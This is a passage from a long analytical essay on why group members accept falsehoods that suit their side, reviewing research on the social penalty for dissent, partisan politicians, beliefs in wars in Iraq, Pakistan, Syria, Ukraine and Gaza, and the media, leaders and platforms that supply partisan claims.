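| Experiment | Extra penalty people expected | Extra penalty people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Different issues | 4.68 − 2.48 = 2.20 | 2.87 − 1.67 = 1.20 |
| Same issues, first version | 4.54 − 3.08 = 1.46 | 2.56 − 2.18 = 0.38 |
| Same issues, larger repeat | 4.42 − 3.13 = 1.29 | 2.74 − 2.10 = 0.64 |

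By this estimate, the actual penalty is between a quarter and a little over half of what people expect. In the first of these experiments, people also rated dissenters from −3 to 3, where 0 was neutral. Dissenters on partisan issues expected a rating of −1.05 but received −0.25, so the typical member disliked them only slightly.

But an average can hide a few harsh reactions, and a dissenter has to live with all of them. Suppose each of a member's 20 friends independently has a 7.9% chance of dropping her, the share of partners who asked for someone else in the chat study. The chance that at least one friend drops her is then 1 − 0.921²⁰, or about 81%, even though any particular friend is unlikely to. Some of those partners may have wanted a change for reasons unrelated to politics, so the real risk per friend could be lower.

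Spelman and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied pairs of strangers in the United States at a time of strong political division. The Twitter users who lost contact with friends after not sharing the same false story did already know each other. A friend may be more forgiving than a stranger because she has other reasons to like the dissenter, or she may feel more betrayed. Online groups could be harsher than pairs, since one angry member can encourage others.

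### The fear of seeming disloyal

Spelman and colleagues think people overestimate the penalty for dissent because they expect others to read too much into a change of mind. In the first gambling and surveillance experiment, dissenters on a supposedly partisan issue expected a loyalty rating of 2.91 out of 7 and got 4.27. On a supposedly non-partisan issue, they expected 4.62 and got 4.72. This difference did not reappear in the larger repeat, where people underestimated how loyal they would seem on both kinds of issue. Worry about seeming disloyal was still associated with expecting more rejection, so it is probably part of the explanation, but it is less clear whether it explains why partisan issues are different.

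The researchers suggest that this caution about dissenting evolved because early humans were safer fearing rejection too often than too rarely. A simpler explanation is that people seldom find out when they have overestimated the risk, since someone who keeps a dissenting opinion to herself never learns how mildly her friends would have reacted.

The exercise that Spelman and colleagues designed to reduce the fear of breaking with the group has been overpraised. In their last study, people who had actually changed their minds listed either three important things they had done for their party, such as donating to a campaign, or three things they had done against it. The first group expected a penalty of 3.33 and the second 3.87, while other members reported 2.36. People who recalled loyal acts therefore still expected a penalty 0.97 higher than other members reported, compared with 1.51 higher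 for those who recalled disloyal acts.

But nobody made predictions without doing one of the two exercises, so the difference could have arisen because recalling disloyal acts made people more afraid. The researchers' check on the exercise suggests this. People who had done neither exercise rated their own loyalty at 5.45 out of 7. The rating was clearly lower, at 4.91, among people who had recalled disloyal acts, while the higher rating of 5.70 among those who had recalled loyal acts could be due to chance. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* (2026) presents the exercise as a practical tool, which seems premature.

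People who expect harsher treatment are also more likely to keep quiet. Among 131 partisans who had changed their minds in the past year, the correlation between expected penalties and self-censorship was weak (0.22). In the experiment with weather alerts, people said they would be more likely to hide a change of mind on a partisan issue (4.68 out of 7) than on a trivial one (3.75). Both findings rely on what people said they do or would do, not on observed behavior.

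If enough members keep quiet, the group looks more united than it is, and the next dissenter has more reason to be afraid. Several findings fit this. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side’s Intolerance* found in four studies with 7,082 people that Democrats and Republicans both think their own side is more extreme than it is. The error was largest for intolerance, such as opposing friendships with the other party. People who thought their side was more extreme were also more nervous about sharing their opinions and did so less often. Lelkes and two co-authors surveyed 9,405 people and found that partisans vastly underestimate how much opinions vary within each party. According to Kellogg Insight, polls suggest that the share of Americans who are afraid to speak their minds rose from 13% in 1954 to 46% in 2022, though many of them may fear opponents or employers more than their own side.

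### Penalties for listening and for mixed feelings

A member can lose approval just for listening to the other side, without changing her mind. S. Christian Wheeler of Stanford and Mohamed Hussein, now at Columbia, asked people to imagine that John, a member of their own party, came across the social media account of Sam, a member of the other party, and either followed him to hear his views or refused to. Gelfand (2024), in *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation*, reports that 55% to 60% of participants found Sam immoral and thought badly of John for listening to him. People who didn't think Sam was immoral didn't mind John listening to him.

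Hussein and Wheeler ran seven main and nine supplementary studies with more than 9,000 people, according to Columbia Business School. The penalty for listening to an opponent appeared whether John read an article or went to a rally, and whether the subject was abortion or gun control. It depended more on who was speaking than on what they said, since people admired John for listening when a member of his own party expressed the same dissenting view. The penalty shrank when participants learned a few personal details about the opponent, such as that he enjoyed walking his dog, or when the opponent wasn't typical of his party.

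A member who wants to correct a mistake may have to get the information from the other side. If her friends see her doing that, she could lose their respect before she has accepted any of the information.

The size of the penalty is uncertain, partly because Hussein and Wheeler's first study compared John following the account only with John blocking it. People rated him higher when he blocked it, but some of them may have been rewarding the block, and a John who ignored the account might have lost nothing. Stafford, in *The costs of being open-minded*, points out that the experiments relied on survey ratings of John, which required no sacrifice from participants, and that participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. He still thinks the effect is real, because the researchers repeated it many times and shared their data and materials. Hussein and Wheeler also studied real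 behavior by collecting Reddit posts from party forums, measuring how open each one was to other views and counting its votes.

Siev, Philipp-Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Endorsing both sides, pleasing neither*, studied people who keep their party's position but admit that the other side has a point. According to Dolan (2024) in *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence*, they first asked 77 students to imagine wanting to make friends in a new place when a topic such as immigration came up. Most preferred to give a two-sided opinion rather than a one-sided one, presumably because they thought it would make them more likeable.

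The researchers then had 618 people read the opinion of someone who was either one-sided or ambivalent about immigration, the death penalty or mask mandates. People generally liked the ambivalent person less. The drop was largest among those who agreed with the person's overall position and had few doubts themselves. Opponents didn't like the ambivalent person more. The results were the same in a second experiment, in which 594 people read opinions about immigration from Mexico, a divisive topic, or from Canada, a less divisive one.

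Studies by Siev and colleagues and by Spelman and colleagues both find a social penalty, the first for nuance and the second for dissent. People seem to underestimate the penalty in Siev's studies, but they overestimate it in Spelman's. The difference may come from the audience. Siev's students imagined a room of new acquaintances whose politics they didn't know, where a balanced opinion looks safe. Spelman's participants knew that a fellow party member would hear they had moved away from the party. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Siev and colleagues didn't ask the students to predict how much others would like them.

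### Voters who crossed over

The penalty seems to be much larger when dissent looks like leaving the group. The dissenters in *Redefining Loyalty* (Loustau and Young, 2026) were 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in the 2024 presidential election. Loustau and Young surveyed them, along with 340 Republicans who supported Trump and 294 Democrats, before and after the vote. Participants rated each group from −100 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

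Trump's supporters were cold towards the Republicans for Harris, and no warmer towards them than towards Democrats. Spelman's participants had been nearly indifferent to a stranger who had changed position on one issue, but these dissenters had backed the rival candidate, which directly harms the party's chances. Trump's supporters were warmer towards defectors they saw as more loyal, more Republican or likely to support the party in future, so they seem to have cared whether the break was permanent.

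The defectors did not think of themselves as disloyal. They rated their own group's loyalty to the party about 2.3 points higher, on a six-point scale, than Trump's supporters did, and they felt cold towards Trump's supporters in return. Loustau and Young conclude that dissenters keep a good opinion of themselves by deciding that real loyalty is loyalty to the party's principles. If so, people can dissent while avoiding much of the discomfort of disloyalty.

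That conclusion may be too optimistic, because Loustau and Young recruited only people who still called themselves Republicans. People who felt like traitors might already have left the party, and the study would have missed them. The group of defectors was also small and had shrunk to 43 people by the last survey.

### Politicians

Ordinary members mostly risk other people's goodwill, but a politician can lose her job, as Liz Cheney did. Cheney, a congresswoman from Wyoming, was the third-ranking Republican in the House of Representatives. In January 2021 she was one of ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump over the attack on the Capitol. In February her Republican colleagues voted by secret ballot, 145 to 61, to keep her in her leadership post. She continued to publicly reject Trump's repeated claim that the election had been stolen, and in May they removed her from the post.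 In August 2022 she lost her primary by about 37 points to a candidate whom Trump had endorsed.

The timing suggests that repeatedly contradicting the claim hurt her standing with colleagues at least as much as the impeachment vote did. This resembles Schachter's result, in which the clubs accepted the actor who came round to their view and rejected the one who didn't. Party leaders said that she was distracting from their message, and they may have been sincere, but that message included a falsehood that many of their voters believed.

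Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Donald Trump in 2021, four did not run again in 2022, four lost their primaries, and two kept their seats. The two who won, Dan Newhouse and David Valadao, ran in states where candidates of all parties compete in a single primary, so they didn't depend only on Republican voters. Jaime Herrera Beutler also ran in such a primary, but lost.

In these ten cases, voters could punish the impeachment vote without caring what the politician thought about the election. Georgia is a better test of whether voters punish the belief itself. Its Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, insisted that Biden had won the state and refused Trump's request to "find" more votes. He won his May 2022 primary with about 52% of the vote against an opponent Trump had endorsed. Brian Kemp, the Republican governor, who had certified Biden's win, beat Trump's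 candidate by about 50 points.

So a politician could reject the claim and survive, even against a challenger Trump supported. Kemp may have fared better than Cheney because he avoided a running public fight with Trump, while she made opposing him her main cause. Georgia's primary rules may also have helped him, since any voter could take part in the Republican primary and some Democrats did. A handful of races can't show how much each factor mattered, but they suggest that the penalty for an accurate statement depends on how much voters see it as an attack on their leader.

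Politicians also have reason to fear a small minority of members who won't tolerate dissent. An ordinary member with mostly tolerant friends can keep the majority of them, but a politician has to win a primary, where the most committed members are the most likely to vote. A politician's statements reach more people than an ordinary member's, so the party has more reason to silence her.

### Changed opinions and corrected facts

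Most of the experiments concern opinions, which are not true or false in the way that a claim about crowd size is. A Democrat who decides that the law should protect gun ownership, for example, has not become more accurate. These experiments measure what members lose by dissenting, so what they lose by being accurate has to be inferred.

Accepting a corrected fact may often hurt a member's standing less. A Republican can accept that Trump's inauguration crowd was the smaller one and still support everything he does, so her friends have little reason to doubt her loyalty. Ghezae and colleagues found that partisans expect people to gain more standing from sharing true stories than false ones. Rejecting a claim should hurt more when it has become a test of loyalty, like the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Even then, an ordinary Republican who rejected it was far from alone, since nearly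 half of the Republicans in Graham and Yair's survey did not endorse it.

Most ordinary members probably lose something by being accurate but expect to lose considerably more, and that expectation keeps some of them quiet. The actual loss is likely to be much greater for people who depend on the group for their living or for nearly all their company. Cheney depended on Republican voters for her seat, and Charles Laughead, by his own account, had given up his other ties for Dorothy Martin's group. Strangers who meet for five minutes in an online survey don't risk losses like these.

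## Does the account hold in wars and ethnic conflicts?

Most of the evidence comes from Americans judging headlines or answering surveys, and few of them would suffer for a mistake. Both loyalty and accuracy matter more in a war. A member who contradicts her own side may be jailed as well as shunned, which should make her more willing to go along with its falsehoods. But someone who lives near the fighting can die because she misunderstood it. If people accept falsehoods that suit their side partly because being wrong usually does them little harm, they should become more accurate where a mistake could kill them.

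### The beliefs that long conflicts produce

The Israeli psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal studies violent conflicts that last at least 25 years and that the people involved think nobody can solve. On his account, each society develops a set of shared beliefs, which he calls an ethos of conflict, with eight themes: our goals are just, our security is in danger, we are a good people, we are the victims, our enemy is illegitimate, we must be patriotic, we must stay united, and we want peace. In *Ethos of conflict*, Bar-Tal, Sharvit and colleagues found that the eight themes fit on a single scale, so a person who accepts one tends to accept the rest.

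In *Maintaining Conflicts*, Bar-Tal (2013) lists five things such beliefs do for members. They explain a frightening situation, justify the in-group's violence, place the in-group above its enemy, prepare people for attacks and persuade them to make sacrifices. Several of these correspond to goals in Van Bavel and Pereira's formula, such as the wish for definite answers, status and moral guidance. War probably gives those goals more weight. A mother whose son is at the front has a stronger reason to believe the war is just than a voter has to believe her president drew a big crowd.

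The account has the most evidence for the belief that one's own group is the victim. Israeli Jews with a strong sense of collective victimhood felt less guilt over Israel's actions against the Palestinians and were more likely to agree that the Palestinians had brought their situation on themselves. Serbian adolescents who saw Serbs as the true victims of the war of 1991–1995 were less willing to acknowledge their group's responsibility for atrocities. People can feel like victims without having suffered direct harm. *A sense of self-perceived collective victimhood in intractable conflicts* (Bar-Tal, Chernyak-Hai and colleagues, 2009) cites a large study in Northern Ireland in which most Catholics and Protestants called themselves victims because others in their group had been hurt.

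These are correlations, so they don't show whether feeling like a victim removes guilt or whether people who feel little guilt find it easier to see themselves as victims. Many of the beliefs also aren't false, since a group may really have suffered terrible harm, and "our cause is just" is a moral judgement. Members are wrong when they conclude that their side is the only victim, or deny the harm it has done.

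Bar-Tal also cites an Israeli study in which the ethos of conflict reduced the psychological harm of exposure to violence. If so, members benefit from these beliefs even when nobody else knows they hold them, and removing the social penalty for dissent might not be enough to change anyone's mind. This resembles Caplan's idea that people enjoy some beliefs for their own sake.

### National narcissism

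Attachment to a nation doesn't always go with false beliefs. National narcissism is the belief that one's nation is great but that others don't recognise it enough. Sternisko, Cichocka and colleagues studied its link to conspiracy theories about COVID-19, using surveys of 950 people in the United States and Britain and data on 50,757 people from 56 countries. People who scored higher on national narcissism were more inclined to believe the theories and to spread them.

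Earlier work by Cichocka and others suggests that the demand for recognition is what matters. In their studies, national narcissism was associated with belief in plots by other groups, but not by members of people's own group. People who felt good about their nation without resentment believed fewer conspiracy theories of either kind. One explanation is that people who think the world undervalues their country need a reason, and a hostile plot supplies one.

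None of this shows that national narcissism causes the beliefs, since someone who already thinks foreigners are plotting against her country may come to feel that they undervalue it. But it may help explain why Hubeny and colleagues found so little when they asked Americans how strongly they identified with like-minded people. That question groups secure members with resentful ones, and their tendencies may cancel out.

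### Air strikes in Iraq

In 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State, or ISIS, in Iraq. Two false stories spread about the campaign. One was that the strikes mainly targeted the Popular Mobilization Forces, a group of largely Shia militias that were also fighting ISIS. The other was that the coalition was mainly helping ISIS. *Views of Sunni and Shia extremism* (Canna, 2017) describes the results of a survey that the political scientist Karl Kaltenthaler and the pollster Munqith Dagher conducted in the summer of 2016 in Iraqi provinces under government control.

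| Share who agreed | Shia Arabs | Sunni Arabs | Kurds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes mainly target the militias | 71% | 38% | 10% |
| Coalition forces mainly help ISIS | 68% | 40% | 4% |
| Strikes are inaccurate and harm civilians | 68% | 59% | 16% |
| The coalition's main goal is to defeat ISIS | 32% | 82% | 72% |

Identity could explain these gaps. Many Iraqi Shia saw the United States as the enemy of Iran and therefore of Shia in general, while Sunni Arabs faced a more immediate threat from ISIS. Differences in knowledge could also explain them. Shia politicians had spread the story about the militias in the Iraqi media, and most Shia lived farther from the strikes than Sunni Arabs did. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Kurds rejected the false claims far more often than Sunni Arabs did. This was probably because most Kurds trusted the United States.

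Daniel Silverman, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks distance from the fighting matters a great deal. In the introduction to *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2024), he gives two reasons why people nearby should be harder to fool. They can check a story against what they and their neighbours have seen, and to stay alive, they need to know who is bombing what. People further away depend on partisan media and can believe whatever suits their view of each side.

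*Seeing is disbelieving* (Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher, 2021) tested this by combining survey answers with records of the strikes. Silverman's book gives a more detailed account. Its Iraq chapter, *Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq* (2024), reports that Iraqis who had lived in areas held by ISIS, where nearly all the strikes fell, were significantly less likely to accept the false claims, as were people who lived closer to recorded strikes.

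This is better evidence than the comparison between sects because it accounts for where people lived. However, both false claims make the coalition look bad. Someone who had suffered under ISIS might reject them because she was glad the coalition was bombing the group, even if she knew no more than anyone else about the targets. She might also fear that criticising the campaign would make Iraqi officials suspect her of sympathising with ISIS. To rule out these explanations, researchers would also need to ask about falsehoods that flatter the coalition.

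The coalition's own casualty figures would have been a good choice. Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, reports that the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed bombed areas of northern Iraq on the ground and concluded that civilian casualties were 31 times more likely than the coalition was admitting. So the third statement in the table was at least partly true. Although 85% of Sunni Arabs supported the strikes, 59% agreed with the statement, so they seem to have noticed this. This is a small piece of evidence that they weren't simply choosing answers that favoured the coalition.

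### Drones in Pakistan

Silverman found a similar pattern in the American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas, on the Afghan border. In *Factual Misperceptions in the US Drone Campaign in Pakistan* (2024), he argues that the strikes were quite precise but that people throughout Pakistani society saw them as indiscriminate. In *Understanding the Appeal and Limits of Misinformation in War* (2024), he adds that people who lived in the targeted areas largely did not share this mistake.

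The gap also appears in polls that the American research group ISPU compared.

| | Outside the tribal areas | Inside the tribal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that strikes kill innocent civilians | 89% | 48% |
| Oppose the strikes or call them "a bad thing" | 97% | 76% |

The first row is poor evidence that people nearby were more accurate. Drone strikes did kill some innocent civilians, so anyone who took the question literally should have agreed with it. Silverman counts a stronger claim as false, namely that the strikes killed mostly civilians. Researchers also had trouble doing large surveys in the tribal areas at the time, and the Carnegie Endowment (2016) criticised the Pew Research Center's polls on drones for drawing mostly on cities that the strikes didn't affect.

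Fear probably doesn't explain the gap. Militants in the tribal areas killed people they accused of spying for the Americans, so frightened residents had good reason to condemn the drones.

The tribal areas differed from the rest of the country by 41 points on the factual question but by only 21 on the policy question, and three-quarters of their residents still opposed the strikes. Silverman limits his theory to facts such as who is winning and who is being hit, and leaves out judgements about whose cause is just. Most of what Bar-Tal calls the ethos of conflict consists of such judgements, so the theory does not cover it. People under bombardment need to know where the bombs are landing, but they are no safer for deciding that the enemy has a point.

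### What Syrian refugees said

For Syria, Silverman used Justin Schon's 2016 interviews with 179 refugees in Istanbul and Izmir. Most of them were Sunni Arabs who opposed the government of Bashar al-Assad. Schon asked whether they had been able to tell rumours from accurate information while in Syria, and 73.7% thought they had.

Silverman (2024), in *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War*, estimates that people who had witnessed none of three kinds of violence (a battle, a beating or torture, a killing) had about a 60% chance of answering yes, compared with about 90% for those who had witnessed all three. The chance also rose with time spent in wartime Syria, from about 30% for those who left almost at once to about 90% for those who stayed more than five years. Education, social connections and opposition to Assad made no clear difference.

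Silverman measured people's confidence, and confident people can be wrong. Gawronski and colleagues found that Americans who felt surer of their judgements showed more partisan bias. One of Silverman's interviewees, from Aleppo, relied on what he saw, but he refused to believe that the government would close the only crossing between the two halves of the city until it did.

Silverman also suggests that witnessing violence helps people judge information more than suffering it does, since being a victim had no significant link to confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance. The estimate was 0.48 (standard error 0.22) for each kind of violence witnessed and 0.25 (standard error 0.19) for each kind suffered. The scales also have different lengths, three items against eight, so a step on one isn't equivalent to a step on the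 other.

Asked for examples, 96 of the refugees recalled 182 claims. They remembered believing about half of the claims that favoured neither side and a smaller share of those that favoured the rebels, even though most of them opposed the government. Rumours that Assad was dead kept appearing, and the refugees said they had almost always known these were false, although his opponents would have welcomed the news. Still, by 2016 everyone knew that Assad was alive, and people may forget that they once hoped otherwise.

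### When danger makes people more credulous

Research in south-east Asia seems to contradict Silverman. In *Rumor Has It*, Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) studied rumours in parts of Thailand and the Philippines with long-running insurgencies. According to Poynter (2017), they interviewed 2,000 people at home in southern Thailand, 400 of them in a comparatively peaceful area, and 1,500 on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They asked people whether they had heard two rumours in each country, one about security and one about the economy, and how far they believed them.

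People were more likely to believe a rumour if it fitted their worldview, if they had heard it before, or if they felt in danger. Education, income, age and gender made no difference. Under Silverman's theory, people in danger should be more careful about what they believe, but these people were less careful.

Part of the explanation may be that feeling threatened is different from living near the fighting. Someone in a quiet town can be frightened, and believing a rumour about a coming attack would itself make her afraid. Rumours also often concern secret plans, which people can't check for themselves. If a false alarm means spending an hour in the cellar and a missed warning could mean death, it is sensible to act on a story she thinks unlikely. Danger would then make people more accurate about what they can see but more likely to believe rumours they can't check.

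*When Misinformation Means the Difference Between Life and Death* (Colley, 2026), a review of Silverman's book, describes a similar limit. Many people who have lived through extreme weather or caught COVID-19 still doubt the science. Silverman guesses that this is because they experience the effects but can't see the causes, just as nobody can watch a vaccine prevent an illness.

The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how much recognizing a false report can depend on being able to check it firsthand. Several Indian television channels reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. People in Karachi could see that the port was still working, but viewers in Delhi had only the television reports.

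### Religion and party in India

Indians who live away from a front line judge claims about one another in much the same conditions as Americans do, except that religion divides them politically as much as party does. During the 2019 election, Sumitra Badrinathan ran a field experiment there with 1,224 people to test how firmly party loyalty holds. Some received an hour of training in spotting false stories. On average the training didn't help, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

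That looks like strong evidence of motivated reasoning, but a later online experiment by Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard, with about 5,100 Indians, had a much more hopeful result. Participants saw false claims that another user had corrected. The corrections substantially reduced belief in the claims, even those closely tied to group identity, and partisan motives did not consistently weaken the effect. Citing a source in the correction made little difference.

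The experiments differ in what they asked of people. Partisans can apply a skill learned in training to the other side's stories and forget it when they read their own, whereas a correction tells them that a particular story is false. The online participants may also have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. Even so, the second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that group members protect falsehoods tied to their identity no matter what. Many participants may have believed the claims only because nobody they knew had objected.

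### Ukraine and Gaza from a distance

Most people who form beliefs about a war live far from it. *Beliefs in Misinformation About COVID-19 and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (Grygarová, Havlík and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,623 Czechs in April and May 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The survey covered four pro-Russian claims, including that Ukraine was developing banned biological weapons. About 10% supported the claims and 31% were undecided. People were more likely to accept the claims if they trusted Russia more and trusted the Czech government, public media and Western allies less.

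These Czechs accepted claims that made their own country's allies look bad, so national loyalty can't be the reason. Perhaps the group that mattered to them was people who distrust the government. Beliefs about the war correlated with beliefs about COVID-19 at 0.57, although one COVID item, about discrimination against Russian and Chinese vaccines, was really about geopolitics and probably raised that figure. The researchers measured trust, not identity, so the results fit differential knowledge just as well, since people who distrust public television will hear different reports about the war from people who trust it.

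In the Gaza war, too, both sides can choose from falsehoods that suit them. Silverman's examples include the claims that Palestinians fake their injuries and that the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was an "inside job". In late November and early December 2023, the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research asked 1,231 Palestinians whether Hamas had committed the atrocities against Israeli civilians that international media had shown in videos. Only 7% said it had, 16% in Gaza and 1% in the West Bank.

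Gazans were closer to the events, and more of them had seen the videos (25%, against 7% in the West Bank), so the difference is in the direction Silverman would predict. They also lived under Hamas, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. But they may have been angrier with Hamas for provoking a war that was destroying their homes, and so readier to believe the worst of it. In any case, living near the fighting in Gaza did not let people see what had happened in Israel, and the great majority in both places either didn't believe that the atrocities had happened or wouldn't tell an interviewer that they did.

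### Fear of the state

A dissenter in the United States mainly worries about what other members of her group will think of her, but under many governments at war she also has to worry about the police. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. That July a court gave Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, seven years in prison for criticising the war at a council meeting. When a Russian tells a pollster that the army doesn't harm civilians, loyalty is only one possible reason, and fear of prosecution is another.

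Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tried to measure how much of Russians' support for the war in Ukraine was insincere. In 2022 they surveyed 3,000 Russians online, asking some directly and using a list experiment for others, who could then answer without revealing their own view of the war. Support was 71% among those asked directly and an estimated 61% in the list experiment. The gap was especially large among people who got their news mainly from television, though one might expect them to be the most persuaded.

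Fear, or at least the wish to seem loyal, probably accounted for about one in seven of the Russians who said they supported the war. Graham and Yair's list experiment on the stolen-election claim found almost no difference between American Republicans' direct answers and their concealed ones. The Russian figure could be too low, because people who don't trust the survey's anonymity may lie in a list experiment too. It also measures support for the war rather than belief in the government's claims, and someone can support a war while knowing that her government lies about it. Still, it suggests that most of the declared support was real, even though Russia imprisons people for publicly opposing the war.

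Surveys are little help in working out whether a particular person believes what they say. The war correspondent Janine di Giovanni listed the Syrian government's atrocities to Maria Saadeh, an aspiring politician who supported the government. Saadeh smiled and asked, "Do you think our president could put down his own people?" She may have believed he couldn't, or wanted to believe it, or known what would happen to her career if she agreed with di Giovanni. Silverman quotes the exchange as an example of someone taken in by propaganda, but Saadeh would have given the same answer in all three cases.

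## Who supplies these claims, and what does AI change?

Someone has to invent a falsehood that suits a group before its members can believe it. The people who spread such claims often have their own reasons, such as a politician who wants votes or a television channel that wants viewers, whatever they privately believe. In Iraq, Shia politicians spread the story that coalition planes were mainly bombing the militias. Generative AI, software that makes text, pictures or video on request, now lets these suppliers produce many more such claims at much lower cost. That would make members less accurate if they had lacked convincing falsehoods before, but it would change little if they already had as many as they wanted.

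### The market for justifications

Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, argues that people often leave biased reasoning to others, although psychologists usually describe it as something people do for themselves, for instance by hunting for flaws in unwelcome evidence. People can't simply decide to believe something, even for money. A partisan who would like to believe that her party is blameless needs reasons that seem good to her. When millions of people want to believe the same thing, others can make a living by supplying the reasons.

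Members reward the people who supply these reasons with subscriptions, admiration, and attention that outlets sell to advertisers. Williams compares a skilled supplier to a defence lawyer, who selects whatever helps the client. Demand for these reasons rises when a group's beliefs are attacked, so a scandal about a party's leader creates an opportunity for anyone who can explain it away.

Suppliers don't have to lie, because they can choose which accurate stories to run. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers give more coverage to Republican scandals, and newspapers with mostly Republican readers give more to Democratic ones. An obvious falsehood is useless to a group member because it gives her no reason to believe anything. Suppliers of false claims therefore benefit when their audience distrusts the people who would correct those claims. Williams's example is Rush Limbaugh, a conservative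 radio host who called government, academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit".

The best evidence that audiences drive the slant of the news comes from the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found that an American newspaper's slant follows its readers' politics. After they accounted for readers' politics and region, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two chosen at random.

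But readers may also choose such a newspaper because they trust it more. Williams replies that some partisans will give up money to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which is hard to explain if they are looking for the truth. He also points out that Republican voters largely accepted Trump's reversal of their party's position on trade, while conservative media kept arguing that Democrats were a threat. He thinks these voters cared more about thinking well of their party than about any particular policy, but they may also have trusted their leaders to know more about trade than they did.

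The supply of partisan media has some effect of its own. DellaVigna and Kaplan, whom Williams cites, found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the 2000 presidential election in towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News. If the channel had only given viewers reasons for what they already wanted to think, its arrival should have changed few votes. Williams accepts that partisan media can intensify loyalties as well as cater to them, and he describes his paper as speculative.

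Suppliers also seem to respond to audiences that check their claims. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, compared the economic output reported by 292 Chinese city governments with estimates from satellite images of lights at night. The governments overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average. After they began posting on the social media platform WeChat, the exaggeration shrank in cities where many residents sued or complained to officials, and grew where few did. The officials were seeking promotion, not flattering a group, but the result suggests that a supplier's honesty depends partly on what the audience will tolerate.

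### Cues from party leaders

Party leaders already have the trust that a new pundit has to earn. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment in which American adults read about a new vaccine. Some read only accurate information, others read misinformation, and a third group read the misinformation and then a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between partisan groups. The correction reduced this perceived harm only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and it worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans.

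*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* leaves open whether American conservatives are more susceptible to misinformation than liberals or whether suppliers just target them more heavily. Members of both parties reacted alike to the same falsehood in the experiment, which favours the targeting explanation, at least for vaccines.

It is less clear from the experiment how much leaders help, because every correction carried a party's name. People may have listened because their own leaders were speaking, or they may have been willing to accept any correction that didn't come from the other side. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, hearing that Trump endorsed a COVID-19 vaccine pushed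 the parties further apart. In April 2021, endorsements from Obama and Biden made unvaccinated people, including Democrats, less willing to get the vaccine. Plain facts about the vaccine sometimes had no effect, but when they had one, it was similar in size for both parties.

Leaders can also make a claim popular very quickly. On 22 September 2025, Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., linked taking the painkiller Tylenol during pregnancy to autism. Earlier studies had given mixed results, and major medical groups cautioned that nobody had proved that Tylenol causes autism. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, 56% of Republicans called the claim definitely or probably true. Only 12% called it definitely false, compared with 59% of Democrats.

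Some of those Republicans may have endorsed the claim to show support for the president. Downs, Drummond Otten and Anglin (2026), in *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism*, argue that people who endorse such a claim may not believe that acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, causes autism. But emergency-room orders of acetaminophen for pregnant women also fell markedly after the announcement, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). Showing support in a survey can't explain that drop, although it may have been due as much to cautious doctors as to loyal patients.

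*Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* points out that Republican leaders have sent inconsistent messages about vaccines, so Republican voters' growing doubts can't come only from following their leaders.

Politicians may in turn follow their audiences. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elected officials' online anti-vaccination statements respond to online engagement*, studied 83,130 tweets about vaccines that American state legislators posted in 2021, of which 3,314 opposed vaccination. Legislators whose earlier anti-vaccine tweets had drawn more engagement were more likely to post others in later months. The anti-vaccine tweets were also more likely than other vaccine tweets to link to unreliable sources. The legislators may have been learning what their followers liked, which would fit Williams's market account. However, legislators with strongly anti-vaccine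 followers might have posted such tweets anyway.

### What platforms reward

Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and posts about opponents attract a lot of it. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the other party raised the odds of a post being shared by 67% on average. The increase was 29% to 57% for news outlets and 58% to 180% for members of Congress. Such posts also drew many more "angry" reactions.

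A post doesn't have to be false to draw engagement. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets correctly announced that Trump had been impeached. But a supplier who has run out of true stories about the other side can get the same engagement with a false one. Posts don't have to be hostile, either. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, found that expressions of solidarity with one's own side also drew engagement after threats to the group during the 2024 American campaign.

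It is harder to show that these rewards change what people think. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that they do in controlled experiments. On real platforms, the effects have been small or absent. When researchers altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users, for example by showing posts in chronological order, the users did not become less polarised.

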